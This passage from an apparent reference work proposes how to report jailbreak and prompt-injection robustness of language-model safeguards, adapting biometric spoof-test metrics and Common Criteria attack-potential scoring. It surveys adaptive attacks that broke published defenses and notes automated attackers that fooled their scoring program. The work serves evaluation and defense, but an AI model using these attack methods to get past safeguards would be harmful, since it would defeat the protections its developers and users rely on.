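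An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development. ISO (2025) circulated the first working draft in April 2025, and by July 2026 the European Association for Biometrics expected the standard to weight attacks by complexity, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The working group includes specialists in both biometrics and information security. One participant explains in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that biometric testers ask how likely an attack is to succeed over many trials, while security testers ask whether they got in.

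A report on a language model therefore has to name the routes of attack it covers. A test of typed messages gives no evidence about harmful instructions in an uploaded document or web page, or about someone who downloads the model's weights and retrains it. Even a company that tests each route separately can mislead people if it publishes the result from one route as the strength of the whole product.

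### Reporting the worst class of jailbreak

A jailbreak report can apply the worst-species rule by publishing the success rate for each class of attack and putting the highest one in the headline. Even two broad classes would change some published headline rates. For Franco's attacks on Opus 4.8, the headline would be the 8.52% for adaptive attacks instead of the pooled 2.0%. Gray Swan's tracker combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks into one break rate for chemical weapons requests. Separate rates would show whether a model that resists a single message complies in a longer conversation.

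A fair objection is that jailbreaks don't divide into species. A fake finger has a material and a mold, but one jailbreak can combine a fictional setting, a change of language and a long conversation, so it could go into any of three classes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that deliberately combines techniques. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and automatically recombined them into a vast range of attacks. With so many combinations, a company could define the classes in whatever way made its product look best.

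Where the tester draws the boundaries between species changes the worst-species rate, even if the scanner performs the same. Take the species that the scanner accepted 40 times in 100, and suppose all 40 accepted fakes were among the 50 thickest. If the tester counts thick and thin fakes as separate species, the worst-species rate rises from 40% to 80%. If the tester instead merges the species with another 100 fakes that the scanner always catches, the rate falls to 20%.

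But species of biometric fakes don't have natural boundaries either. ISO observes that fingerprint fakes vary in age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture, and that it is easy to define tens of thousands of species from current materials alone. Testers can cope with this because someone writes a list of species for them. The FIDO Alliance specifies species for each kind of biometric, and since a 2017 draft it has required laboratories to get approval for their choices when they test a kind of biometric that the list doesn't cover.

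Jailbreak testers could similarly define classes of attack by how the attacker builds them, fix those classes before seeing any results, and publish the counts for each technique so that readers can regroup them. An attack that combines several techniques could count toward each one, and common combinations could also have their own rates. This would make it much harder to hide a weakness by merging classes after the test.

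Two companies' worst-class rates wouldn't be comparable if the companies used different lists of attack classes. Comparing them would require a shared list and someone independent to keep it current. That would probably be harder than in biometrics, since a new way of phrasing a request needs no materials and can spread in a day. Very narrow classes would also leave too few attempts in each, and chance would then inflate the highest rate. A company that reports by class on its own list still gives readers more information than one that publishes only an average, because they can see which attacks it tried and where its defense was weakest.

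### Reporting false refusals alongside

Any detector can catch more fakes if it also rejects more genuine users. ISO therefore requires reports to give both the rate at which fakes are accepted (APCER) and the rate at which genuine users are rejected (BPCER), and forbids combining them into one aggregate, such as their average. It does allow a single figure that gives the BPCER at a stated APCER. For example, a company could report that its detector rejects 3% of genuine users when set to accept 5% of fakes. Similarly, a developer with an adjustable classifier could report its false refusal rate at a fixed success rate for the most effective class of attack.

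In an odd exception to the rule, ISO requires testers of full systems to report the sum of the IAPAR and the false reject rate, the share of genuine users whom the system turns away. In ISO's example, a strict matching threshold keeps out every fake but rejects 65% of genuine users, for a sum of 65%. A looser threshold lets in 41% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine users, for a sum of 42%. The sum shows that the first setting is useless despite its perfect security score, but it also makes the second look better even though it lets in many fakes. ISO reduces this problem by also requiring testers to report the two rates separately.

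The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, shows the value of measuring false refusals and the drawback of combining them with another measure. It draws on five evaluations and tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so refusing everything doesn't earn the top score. It then takes a weighted mean of the two results, with more weight on refusals.

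Suppose refusals of harmful requests counted twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. A bank choosing a customer service assistant and a laboratory choosing a research assistant might reasonably prefer different models despite the equal scores. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate on its own, which helps. By ISO's logic, the two rates should come first and the index should be optional.

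The choice of harmless requests also matters. ISO points out that errors with genuine users can be most common among people whose fingers are dirty or whose presentations are only just good enough, so a test that used only clean fingers would miss these errors. Similarly, most ordinary chatbot traffic is clearly harmless. Anthropic measured its small increase in refusals on such traffic, and the increase could be much larger for toxicologists or security engineers. Test sets such as Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* test for this problem directly by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. *XSTest* has 450 prompts, and the lab now lists it as saturated, so a good score no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

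The FIDO Alliance also requires the company to keep one matching threshold for the whole test, so that false accepts and false rejects are measured at the same setting. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could measure jailbreak resistance with its classifier at its strictest setting and false refusals at a looser one, then publish two accurate rates that no single setting achieves.

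## How Common Criteria grades an attacker

ISO's worst-species figure covers only fakes that need no more than a chosen amount of effort, so somebody first has to grade the effort. Common Criteria has a method for this. A company that wants a certificate writes down what its product protects and how strong an attacker it should withstand. A licensed laboratory then studies the product, tries to break it and reports to a certification body. The European Union based its first cybersecurity certification scheme on Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

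The laboratory's search for weaknesses is called the vulnerability analysis, and it has five levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5. At the lowest levels, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, and at the higher levels they also work methodically through the product's design documents. Each level assumes an attacker with a certain attack potential: Basic for VAN.1 and VAN.2, Enhanced-Basic for VAN.3, Moderate for VAN.4 and High for VAN.5. A company whose product passes at VAN.3 can therefore claim, without giving a percentage, that the product resists an attacker of Enhanced-Basic potential.

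A certified product can still have known weaknesses if they are too hard for the assumed attacker to exploit. FMV, Sweden's certification body, explains that a VAN.2 analysis would not cover attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A buyer who expects stronger attackers has to ask for a higher level.

### The five factors and their points

Evaluators calculate attack potential by scoring five factors and adding up the points. The current values are in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology that evaluators follow:

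| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack cannot work) |
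| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers spotting the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

Expertise is the attacker's general skill. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Ten proficient people working together are still rated proficient. The "multiple experts" level applies only if different steps of the attack need experts in different fields, such as cryptography and hardware.

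Knowledge of the product means information about this particular design. The company shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within certain teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals.

The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult otherwise. The window can also be too short for the attack to work, for example if the attack takes two weeks and the company changes the secret key every week.

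Standard equipment is easy to get. Specialized equipment takes some effort to buy or build, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

The total determines which levels the product can still meet:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
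| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

Evaluators apply this table to every attack that succeeds, so the easiest one limits the level a product can reach. If a company claims VAN.5 and the laboratory breaks the product with a 21-point attack, the product fails, no matter how many other attacks it stopped. As with the worst-species rate, a company can't improve the result by adding attacks that its product already blocks. Evaluators also have to consider combinations of weaknesses, because one can make another easier to exploit.

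### How a low success rate turns into effort

Common Criteria doesn't report a success rate, but an attack that rarely works takes more attempts, which can add points to the attack's rating. Its example is a terminal protected by a passcode, which in the worst case has only four digits. The digits must all be different and can't form a run such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible codes, so an attacker would need 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count every five minutes. An attacker who stops at five guesses before each reset can make 60 an hour and would get in after about 42 hours on average.

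A single random guess has a 1 in 5,026 chance of succeeding, so the terminal blocks 99.98% of guesses. Yet a layman with no special equipment could break in within days. The methodology scores this attack at 1. The points table seems to give 2, with one point for up to a week's work and one for easy access, but both scores are in the lowest band.

The same calculation works for jailbreaks. A defense that blocks 98% of attempts lets through about one in 50. If the attacker can send 50 messages in an hour, the defense adds almost nothing to the effort. If the developer also bans each account after five tries, the defense rate is still 98%, but the attacker needs about ten accounts on average, which makes the attack harder.

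### What the points leave out

Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential in principle, but gives it no points. Evaluators can seldom estimate the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, and people value the same asset differently. A company can still consider motivation when deciding which level to aim for.

The point values are a convention. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for different technologies. Evaluators can also choose a value between two steps when a case is close to the boundary, so two laboratories could score the same attack differently.

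Very different attackers can also get the same total. A layman who works for three months with public information and a home computer scores 10, as does an expert who breaks the same product in a day with specialized equipment. Companies would want to know which kind of attacker the total describes, because some worry about patient amateurs and others about professional criminals. Evaluators should therefore publish the five scores along with the total.

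### Why smartcards get two scores

The general methodology gives an attack one score, covering everything from the first idea to the successful break. Smartcard evaluators split the attack into two phases, because the people who rely on the certificates need to know how difficult an attack will be after somebody has published instructions for it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the rules for the European scheme. ENISA took the method from the Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 document of the same name, which draws on the industry's experience with evaluations.

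The first phase, identification, covers working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. The second phase, exploitation, covers repeating the attack on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this by following the script. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case, because rival criminal groups might not share what they know.

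| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0/0 if public; 2/2 if restricted; 4/3 if sensitive; 6/5 if critical; 9/not practical if critical+ (known to only a few individuals) |
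| Access to the product | Under 10 cards 0/0; under 30 cards 1/2; under 100 cards 2/4; over 100 cards 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialized 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Evaluators add the scores from the two phases. If the easiest attack scores 15 or less, the card gets no rating. That attack must score at least 16 for the card to count as resistant to Basic attackers, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High.

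Suppose an expert spends three weeks (3 points for time and 5 for expertise) developing an attack on a bank card. The expert uses restricted documents (2), 20 cards (1) and specialized equipment (3), for an identification score of 14. A proficient criminal can then repeat the attack in half a day (3 for time and 2 for expertise) using the same kind of equipment (4), for an exploitation score of 9. The total is 23, so the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers.

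Suppose that every card contains the same master key and that the expert's attack reveals it. The script would include the key, so nobody would have to attack a second card. Under ENISA's rule, exploitation then gets no points. The total falls to 14 and the card gets no rating, although the expert's work was just as hard. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste raises a similar problem.

Time counts for more in exploitation, where half a day's work scores 3 points, than in identification, where it scores only 1. This is probably because the attacker has to spend the exploitation time again for every card.

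### Giving testers an advantage and correcting for it

The main addition to the list is a factor for open samples, which are special cards that let the evaluator run test software or switch off some of the protections. Evaluators can also get cards whose secret keys they already know, so they can quickly check whether an attack is recovering the right key. Both kinds of card save a lot of time, but a criminal would have trouble getting them.

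ENISA has evaluators calculate the score twice. The first score covers the work they did and adds points for how closely the company guards the samples. The second estimates what an attacker without the samples would have needed. Normally, the lower total counts. Suppose an evaluator takes a few days with closely guarded samples, which scores 2 for time and 5 for the samples, or 7 in total. Without the samples, the same attack would have taken more than a month, which scores 5. If nothing else differs, the attack scores 5 rather than 7. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't.

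OpenAI's red-teamers and the participants in Anthropic's demonstration had help that a real attacker would lack, and readers of the published jailbreak results have to guess how much that help mattered. ENISA's rule would require the tester to estimate its effect and show the calculation.

Evaluators also have to estimate how long some attacks would take, because they seldom spend more than three months attacking one product. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at VAN.5. An evaluator who believes an attack would take longer than four months needs measurements to support the extrapolation. The company can challenge the score before the certification body decides.

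Evaluators give a new type of attack points for the time and expertise that went into developing it, but they stop once the certification body decides that the attack has become established. A product's rating can therefore fall without any change to the product.

Other technologies have their own tables. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), which covers products such as payment terminals with protective casings, assigns an expert 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for smartcards, so totals from different tables are not comparable.

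### Attack potential in biometrics

Biometric evaluators had a practical reason to grade effort. Germany's information security agency examined how little effort it would take to fool a wide range of fingerprint scanners (BSI, 2010). It tested 12 scanners of five types with their spoof detection turned off. After trying only five basic kinds of fake, it found one that fooled every type of scanner every time.

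The agency also supported protection profiles, which are reusable statements of the security requirements for a type of product. *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile based on OSP* (Leidner and Tekampe, 2009) covers systems that detect fake fingers. A supporting document from Common Criteria (2010) gives worked examples of attacks on biometric systems. *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile (BMPP)* (Tekampe, ed., 2021) covers presentation attack detection.

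The international standard ISO/IEC 19989 then brought spoofing tests and attack grading together. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), has two sets of tests. The first measures the detector's error rates against prepared fakes, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. In the second, evaluators vary the fakes to look for weaknesses and rate what they find by attack potential, a measure of how hard somebody had to work to get past the detector.

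An invented example shows how the rating works for a face scanner. The scores use the general points table:

| Factor | Printed photograph | Custom-made mask |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | An hour: 0 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert mask maker: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 |
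| Total | 1 | 13 |

A scanner that accepts the photograph fails at every level. If it rejects photographs but accepts the mask, it can still meet VAN.2, because the mask attack needs Enhanced-Basic potential. One more point would put the mask in the Moderate band. A mask that works one time in five would score the same as one that works every time, unless the scanner locks after a few failures, so that the attacker needs more opportunities.

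Evaluators don't have to score every fake from scratch. The Biometrics iTC, an international group that writes requirements for biometric products, keeps a toolbox of fingerprint attacks. Each attack has a suggested attack potential rating, and the ones the group adds to the evaluation requirements are meant to be those rated Basic (Biometrics iTC, 2023). A shared list like this would help jailbreak testers, because laboratories that disagreed about a new attack would still start from the same scores for familiar ones.

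### Setting the tester's effort in advance

A full Common Criteria evaluation can take a long time and require a lot of documentation. More than a decade ago, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced a lighter scheme that gives the laboratory a fixed amount of time. Germany followed in 2021. ANSSI and BSI (2022) explain that the French scheme was meant to reduce manufacturers' preparation and concentrate testing on the parts that matter most to the security claims. According to BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)*, the German scheme is also meant to make certification times short and predictable.

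The European standard EN 17640 turned this approach into a common method in October 2022. According to CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022), it is compatible with the French and German schemes and with similar ones in Spain and the Netherlands. Under the text in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, the organization running each scheme first assesses the risks in its field, then decides what attack potential each assurance level should assume, chooses the evaluation tasks and sets their parameters, such as the number of days for each task. The standard requires penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break the product, only at the highest of its three levels.

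A fixed testing time makes the tester's effort easy to report and compare. iBeta's spoofing tests already set a time limit for each species. A jailbreak laboratory could promise 20 person-days of testing by two people with stated skills. Every developer would then face the same length of test, and none could stop it early because the first week went well.

But the tester's effort differs from the attacker's. The hours that people spent on Anthropic's reward program measure how hard they looked for a universal jailbreak. If someone had found one on the first afternoon, its attack potential would have been low, however long everyone else spent. A good report would therefore give both the hours spent testing and the attack potential of any jailbreak found.

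EN 17640 includes a way to calculate attack potential but warns that fixed-time schemes are unlikely to handle Moderate or High attackers. Evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match what such an attacker could learn. An AI developer that gives testers only a week of chat access could therefore make a reasonable claim about casual misuse, but would have little basis for a claim about attacks by a well-funded team.

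### Translating the factors to jailbreaks

The following translation is this reference's own proposal and has no standing in Common Criteria. It keeps the general points table, including the point values for time, and changes what the factors refer to:

| Factor | What it means for a jailbreak | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Working time until the attacker gets a useful answer | As in the general table |
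| Expertise | Skill in attacking models, and knowledge of the harmful subject | Neither 0; proficient in at least one 3; expert in one 6; expert in both, if separate steps need them 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Information about the classifiers and the policies behind them | Published 0; shared with outside testers under an agreement 3; limited to certain teams 7; limited to a few employees 11 |
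| Window of opportunity | Accounts, rate limits and bans | No real limit 0; under a day and under 10 accounts 1; under a month and under 100 accounts 4; anything more 10 |
| Equipment | Computing power and helper models | Ordinary computer and public models 0; large rented cluster or extensive attack software 4; specially developed attacker model 7 |

Evaluators should time an attack until the attacker has a useful answer, because getting past the refusal isn't enough. ENISA has a similar rule for security boxes. An attack is complete only when the attacker reaches what the product protects, so breaking a security function on the way doesn't complete it.

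Evaluators need a rule for counting the time an automated search takes. For security boxes, ENISA counts a day as 8 hours, a week as 40 and a month as 180, and divides unattended machine time by three because a computer can run around the clock. A program that searches for jailbreaks unattended for 72 hours would count as 24 working hours, or three days. This is a reasonable starting point, but it works poorly if the attacker can run a thousand copies of the program at once. In that case, the extra computing power should count as equipment.

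Expertise should be graded in two parts because someone who is good at breaking safeguards may not be able to tell whether an answer about chemistry is correct. An attack gets the points for multiple experts only if it needs both kinds of expertise. If the model's answer is clear enough for anyone to use, the attack doesn't need a chemist, and including one should not raise the score.

For jailbreaks, accounts replace copies of the product in grading the window of opportunity. A jailbreaker may lose accounts to bans, just as a smartcard attacker may destroy cards while testing them. A developer should be cautious about claiming that its bans leave no window. Common Criteria similarly notes that security patrols can rule out an attack that needs two weeks of undetected physical access, but not one carried out over a network.

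Equipment is hard to price because attackers can rent computing power. Smartcard evaluators count equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard and equipment over €200,000 as bespoke, but they can lower the classification if an attacker could rent the equipment. The same should apply to a cluster that would cost millions to buy but only a few hundred dollars to rent for a day.

### Two jailbreaks scored

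Suppose a novice finds a jailbreak in an afternoon, using one account and a laptop. A team finds another after two months. The team includes an expert in attacking models and a chemist, and the attack needs both. The developer has briefed them on its classifiers under a non-disclosure agreement. They work mostly offline but need three weeks on the live system, where they lose 40 accounts to bans. They also write extensive attack software.

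| Factor | Novice | Specialist team |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 26 |
| Attack potential needed | Basic | Beyond High |

The safeguard could meet VAN.5 if only the team's jailbreak works, but it fails at every level if the novice's also works. An attack success rate would count each jailbreak as one success.

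The account bans raise the team's score. If the developer didn't monitor accounts, the team would get 0 for the window of opportunity, and its total would fall to 22. The safeguard could then meet only VAN.4. An effort score can include account bans, which most jailbreak percentages leave out.

Effort scores would also separate Alder and Birch, the two invented companies that each blocked 95% of attacks. Anybody could copy one of Alder's published prompts in a few minutes, which would score 0 or 1. A jailbreak that took one of Birch's specialists the full six weeks would score at least 16: 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for the briefing. But Birch has to report its easiest jailbreak. If a specialist found one on the first afternoon, it would score about 9 or 10, on the border between the two lowest bands.

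That example also shows that the table is too coarse for easy jailbreaks. A five-minute attack and one that takes a full working day both score 0 for time. The lowest band includes both a novice's lucky guess and an afternoon's work by an expert with inside information, which a developer would want to treat very differently. The smartcard table at least separates an hour from a day. A version for language models should have more steps at the low end, and testers would need to try it on real jailbreaks before anyone relied on its bands.

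Another weakness of the single total is that it includes the team's two months of work, even though a second person may be able to paste in the finished jailbreak within minutes.

Scores will also go out of date as helper models improve. Common Criteria notes that attackers need less expertise once others have released good tools for free. If a public model can do the work of the team's expert, the attack loses points for expertise and gains none for equipment, because public models count as standard. The safeguard would then be easier to break even if nobody had changed it, so a published score needs a date and a list of the helper models the testers used.

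## The case for testing with attacks designed against the defense

An effort score covers only attacks that someone has found. If evaluators try only published jailbreaks and all of them fail, the safeguard gets the best possible score, even if someone could have broken it with an afternoon's work on an attack designed for it. Many security researchers conclude that using only attacks older than the defense does not test it at all.

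Developers can read published attacks and train their defenses on them. If a developer trains a classifier on a thousand known jailbreaks and it then blocks all thousand, the result shows that the training worked but is little evidence that the classifier will block new jailbreaks. A real attacker sees the finished defense, or at least its refusals, before deciding what to try.

### Lessons from image classifiers

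The argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The usual attack follows the gradient, a calculation of how changing each pixel would push the classifier toward a mistake.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven made the gradient useless, which stopped the standard attacks but did much less against attacks that worked around this. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, and its classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses that held up trained the classifier on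 adversarial examples, but their accuracies under attack were only 47% and 15%.

The same paper recommends a summary figure that is stricter than the worst-species rate. The tester takes the most successful attack on each image and only then averages over the images. Suppose two jailbreak techniques each break 50 of 100 requests, but a different 50. The worst-class rate is 50%, yet an attacker who tries both techniques breaks all 100. In general,

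worst-class rate = highest, over attacks, of (average success over requests)

best-attack rate = average, over requests, of (highest success over attacks)

and the best-attack rate is never the lower of the two.

Developers tested almost no new defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but they tested a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defenses and got past all of them. Often the developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

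Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient and cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. By 2022 it had become common to treat the list as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that it isn't. Any fixed procedure for adaptive testing is likely to give similar false assurance, because developers will build defenses that pass it.

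### Twelve language model defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers forgot all this when they turned to language models. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Only two of the 12 were tested for jailbreak resistance. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Attackers use similar techniques for both, but the evidence on jailbreaks alone is more limited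 than the total of 12 broken defenses suggests.

The team used four classes of attacker and chose whichever seemed likeliest to beat each defense:

- In the automated search, one language model kept revising earlier attempts and another scored them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model practiced against the defense and improved through trial and error. It got 32 sessions of five tries for each sample, or 160 tries.
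- In a public competition, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.
- A gradient method, adapted from the image work, served against one defense only.

Automated attackers sometimes learned to fool the scoring program instead of the defense, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Defense | Approach | Earlier attack success rate | Rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
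| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 2% (developers' claim) | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Near zero (developers' claim) | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions | 0–28% (retest) | 95% or more on three of four models |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% (retest) | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% (retest) | 89% |

"Retest" means that Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's fixed attacks themselves. The PIGuard and MELON rates are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two jailbreak defenses did no better, with attacks succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

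Human competitors did better than the search program. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and the competitors together succeeded in all of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most single submissions failed, though. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% succeeded. On another model, submissions succeeded more often with a detector switched on (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). This is probably because different people sent different numbers of attempts, which makes the two rates not comparable, rather than because the detector helped the attackers.

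### What makes a test adaptive

By Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, uses knowledge of it, and respects no limits except those in the threat model. If the developer then changes the defense, the test has to be repeated with knowledge of the new version. In practice a test can meet this definition well or badly in at least four ways:

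| | Barely adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker knows that some defense exists | The attacker has the design, the code and the exact rules |
| Feedback | No sign of whether an attempt worked | A verdict, a score or the model's reasoning after every try |
| Freedom | Rewording attacks from a list | Any method, including a new one |
| Motive | A developer checking its own product | An outsider who gets paid only for a break |

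An attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter a lot or very little. The search program beat MELON on one model in 76% of cases without information about how the defense worked and in 95% with it. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), attacks chosen with the defense in mind raised a measure of risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.57 to 0.87 for one model, but only from 0.037 to 0.044 for another. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) separates attackers who don't know about a defense, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, and it makes no claim about attackers who know the rule. More developers should state as clearly which attackers their results cover.

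An adaptive attack that gets no feedback can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026) describes attacking several defended models with a program that learns from its successes, but against most of them it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as robustness, though a less careful developer could have reported it as "0% under adaptive attack".

Papers use the label "adaptive" most loosely when it comes to the attacker's freedom to change method. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the "adaptive" attacks add known patterns to existing jailbreaks and swap words for synonyms, but the swaps made the jailbreaks easier to detect. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that some of its adaptive variants lowered the baseline success rate, so they were weaker than the attacks they replaced. Data Sentinel's developers had also tested it against their own adaptive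 attacks, and it missed almost none.

The tester's motive is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. A developer who attacks its own defense knows where to look for weaknesses but has a reason to stop early. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses, and then to make it easy for others to try.

Readers learn little from the word "adaptive" in a report unless the tester also describes what the attackers knew, what they could see, what they could change and what they stood to gain.

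### Whether everything breaks

One objection is that an attacker with no limits will break any defense, so the test can't distinguish good defenses from bad ones. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They set out to learn whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break, and they warn readers not to compare their rates across defenses. They don't consider a defense secure in the way that good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in a day. Athalye and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

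That holds for a safeguard that breaks in ten seconds, but it doesn't help a company choose between one that breaks in an hour and one that breaks in three months.

The results do distinguish between defenses more than the objection predicts, though. These are the search program's success rates against six of them, along with the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completed:

| Defense | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
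|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

On GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time, with or without a defense. A static test would therefore have given a perfect score to an undefended model. In the adaptive test, PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini but lost almost half the ordinary tasks. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that defenses of this type add no robustness. However, the adaptive search's results vary a lot from run to run, and each scenario got only one run.

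*AgentSecBench* (2026) argues that comparing two defenses is meaningless if one of them faced a stronger attack, and it gives every defense the same task. But an attack designed for one defense will usually be a bad test of another, so comparisons should hold the attacker's resources equal and let the attacks differ. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) applies part of this idea by giving competing attacks the same access and number of queries.

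Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They used the same AI attacker against seven models, without the outer safeguards that Google adds to its own. With up to 150 tries per scenario, the share of scenarios in which a model resisted every attempt ranged from 1% for two Chinese models to 87% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so this kind of test can reveal differences between defenses. Argon's score also depended on the attacker. It resisted every attempt in all scenarios against three weaker attackers, but in only 66% of scenarios when the strongest attacker had 320 tries. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so these rates measure whether models follow planted instructions, not how much damage results.

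Other work from 2026 mostly supports the view that static tests overstate how well defenses work, though by varying amounts. On one small model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On another, the gap was 11.5 points.

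Some defenses that don't rely on the model to protect itself have held up against adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine setups for protecting secrets, which an AI attacker tried to extract over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. An ordinary software filter that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a mathematically proven limit on what the model can authorize with a defense whose strength could only be measured. No adaptive attacker got past the limit, while the share of attacks stopped by the measured defense fell from 94% to 87%. In a small preliminary test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks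 on a defense outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% after.

Nasr and colleagues did not test a related group of designs, in which the system plans its actions before it reads anything untrustworthy, because their attacks were bound to fail against these designs in most scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. Still, "all 12 defenses broke" applies only to the defenses they chose to attack.

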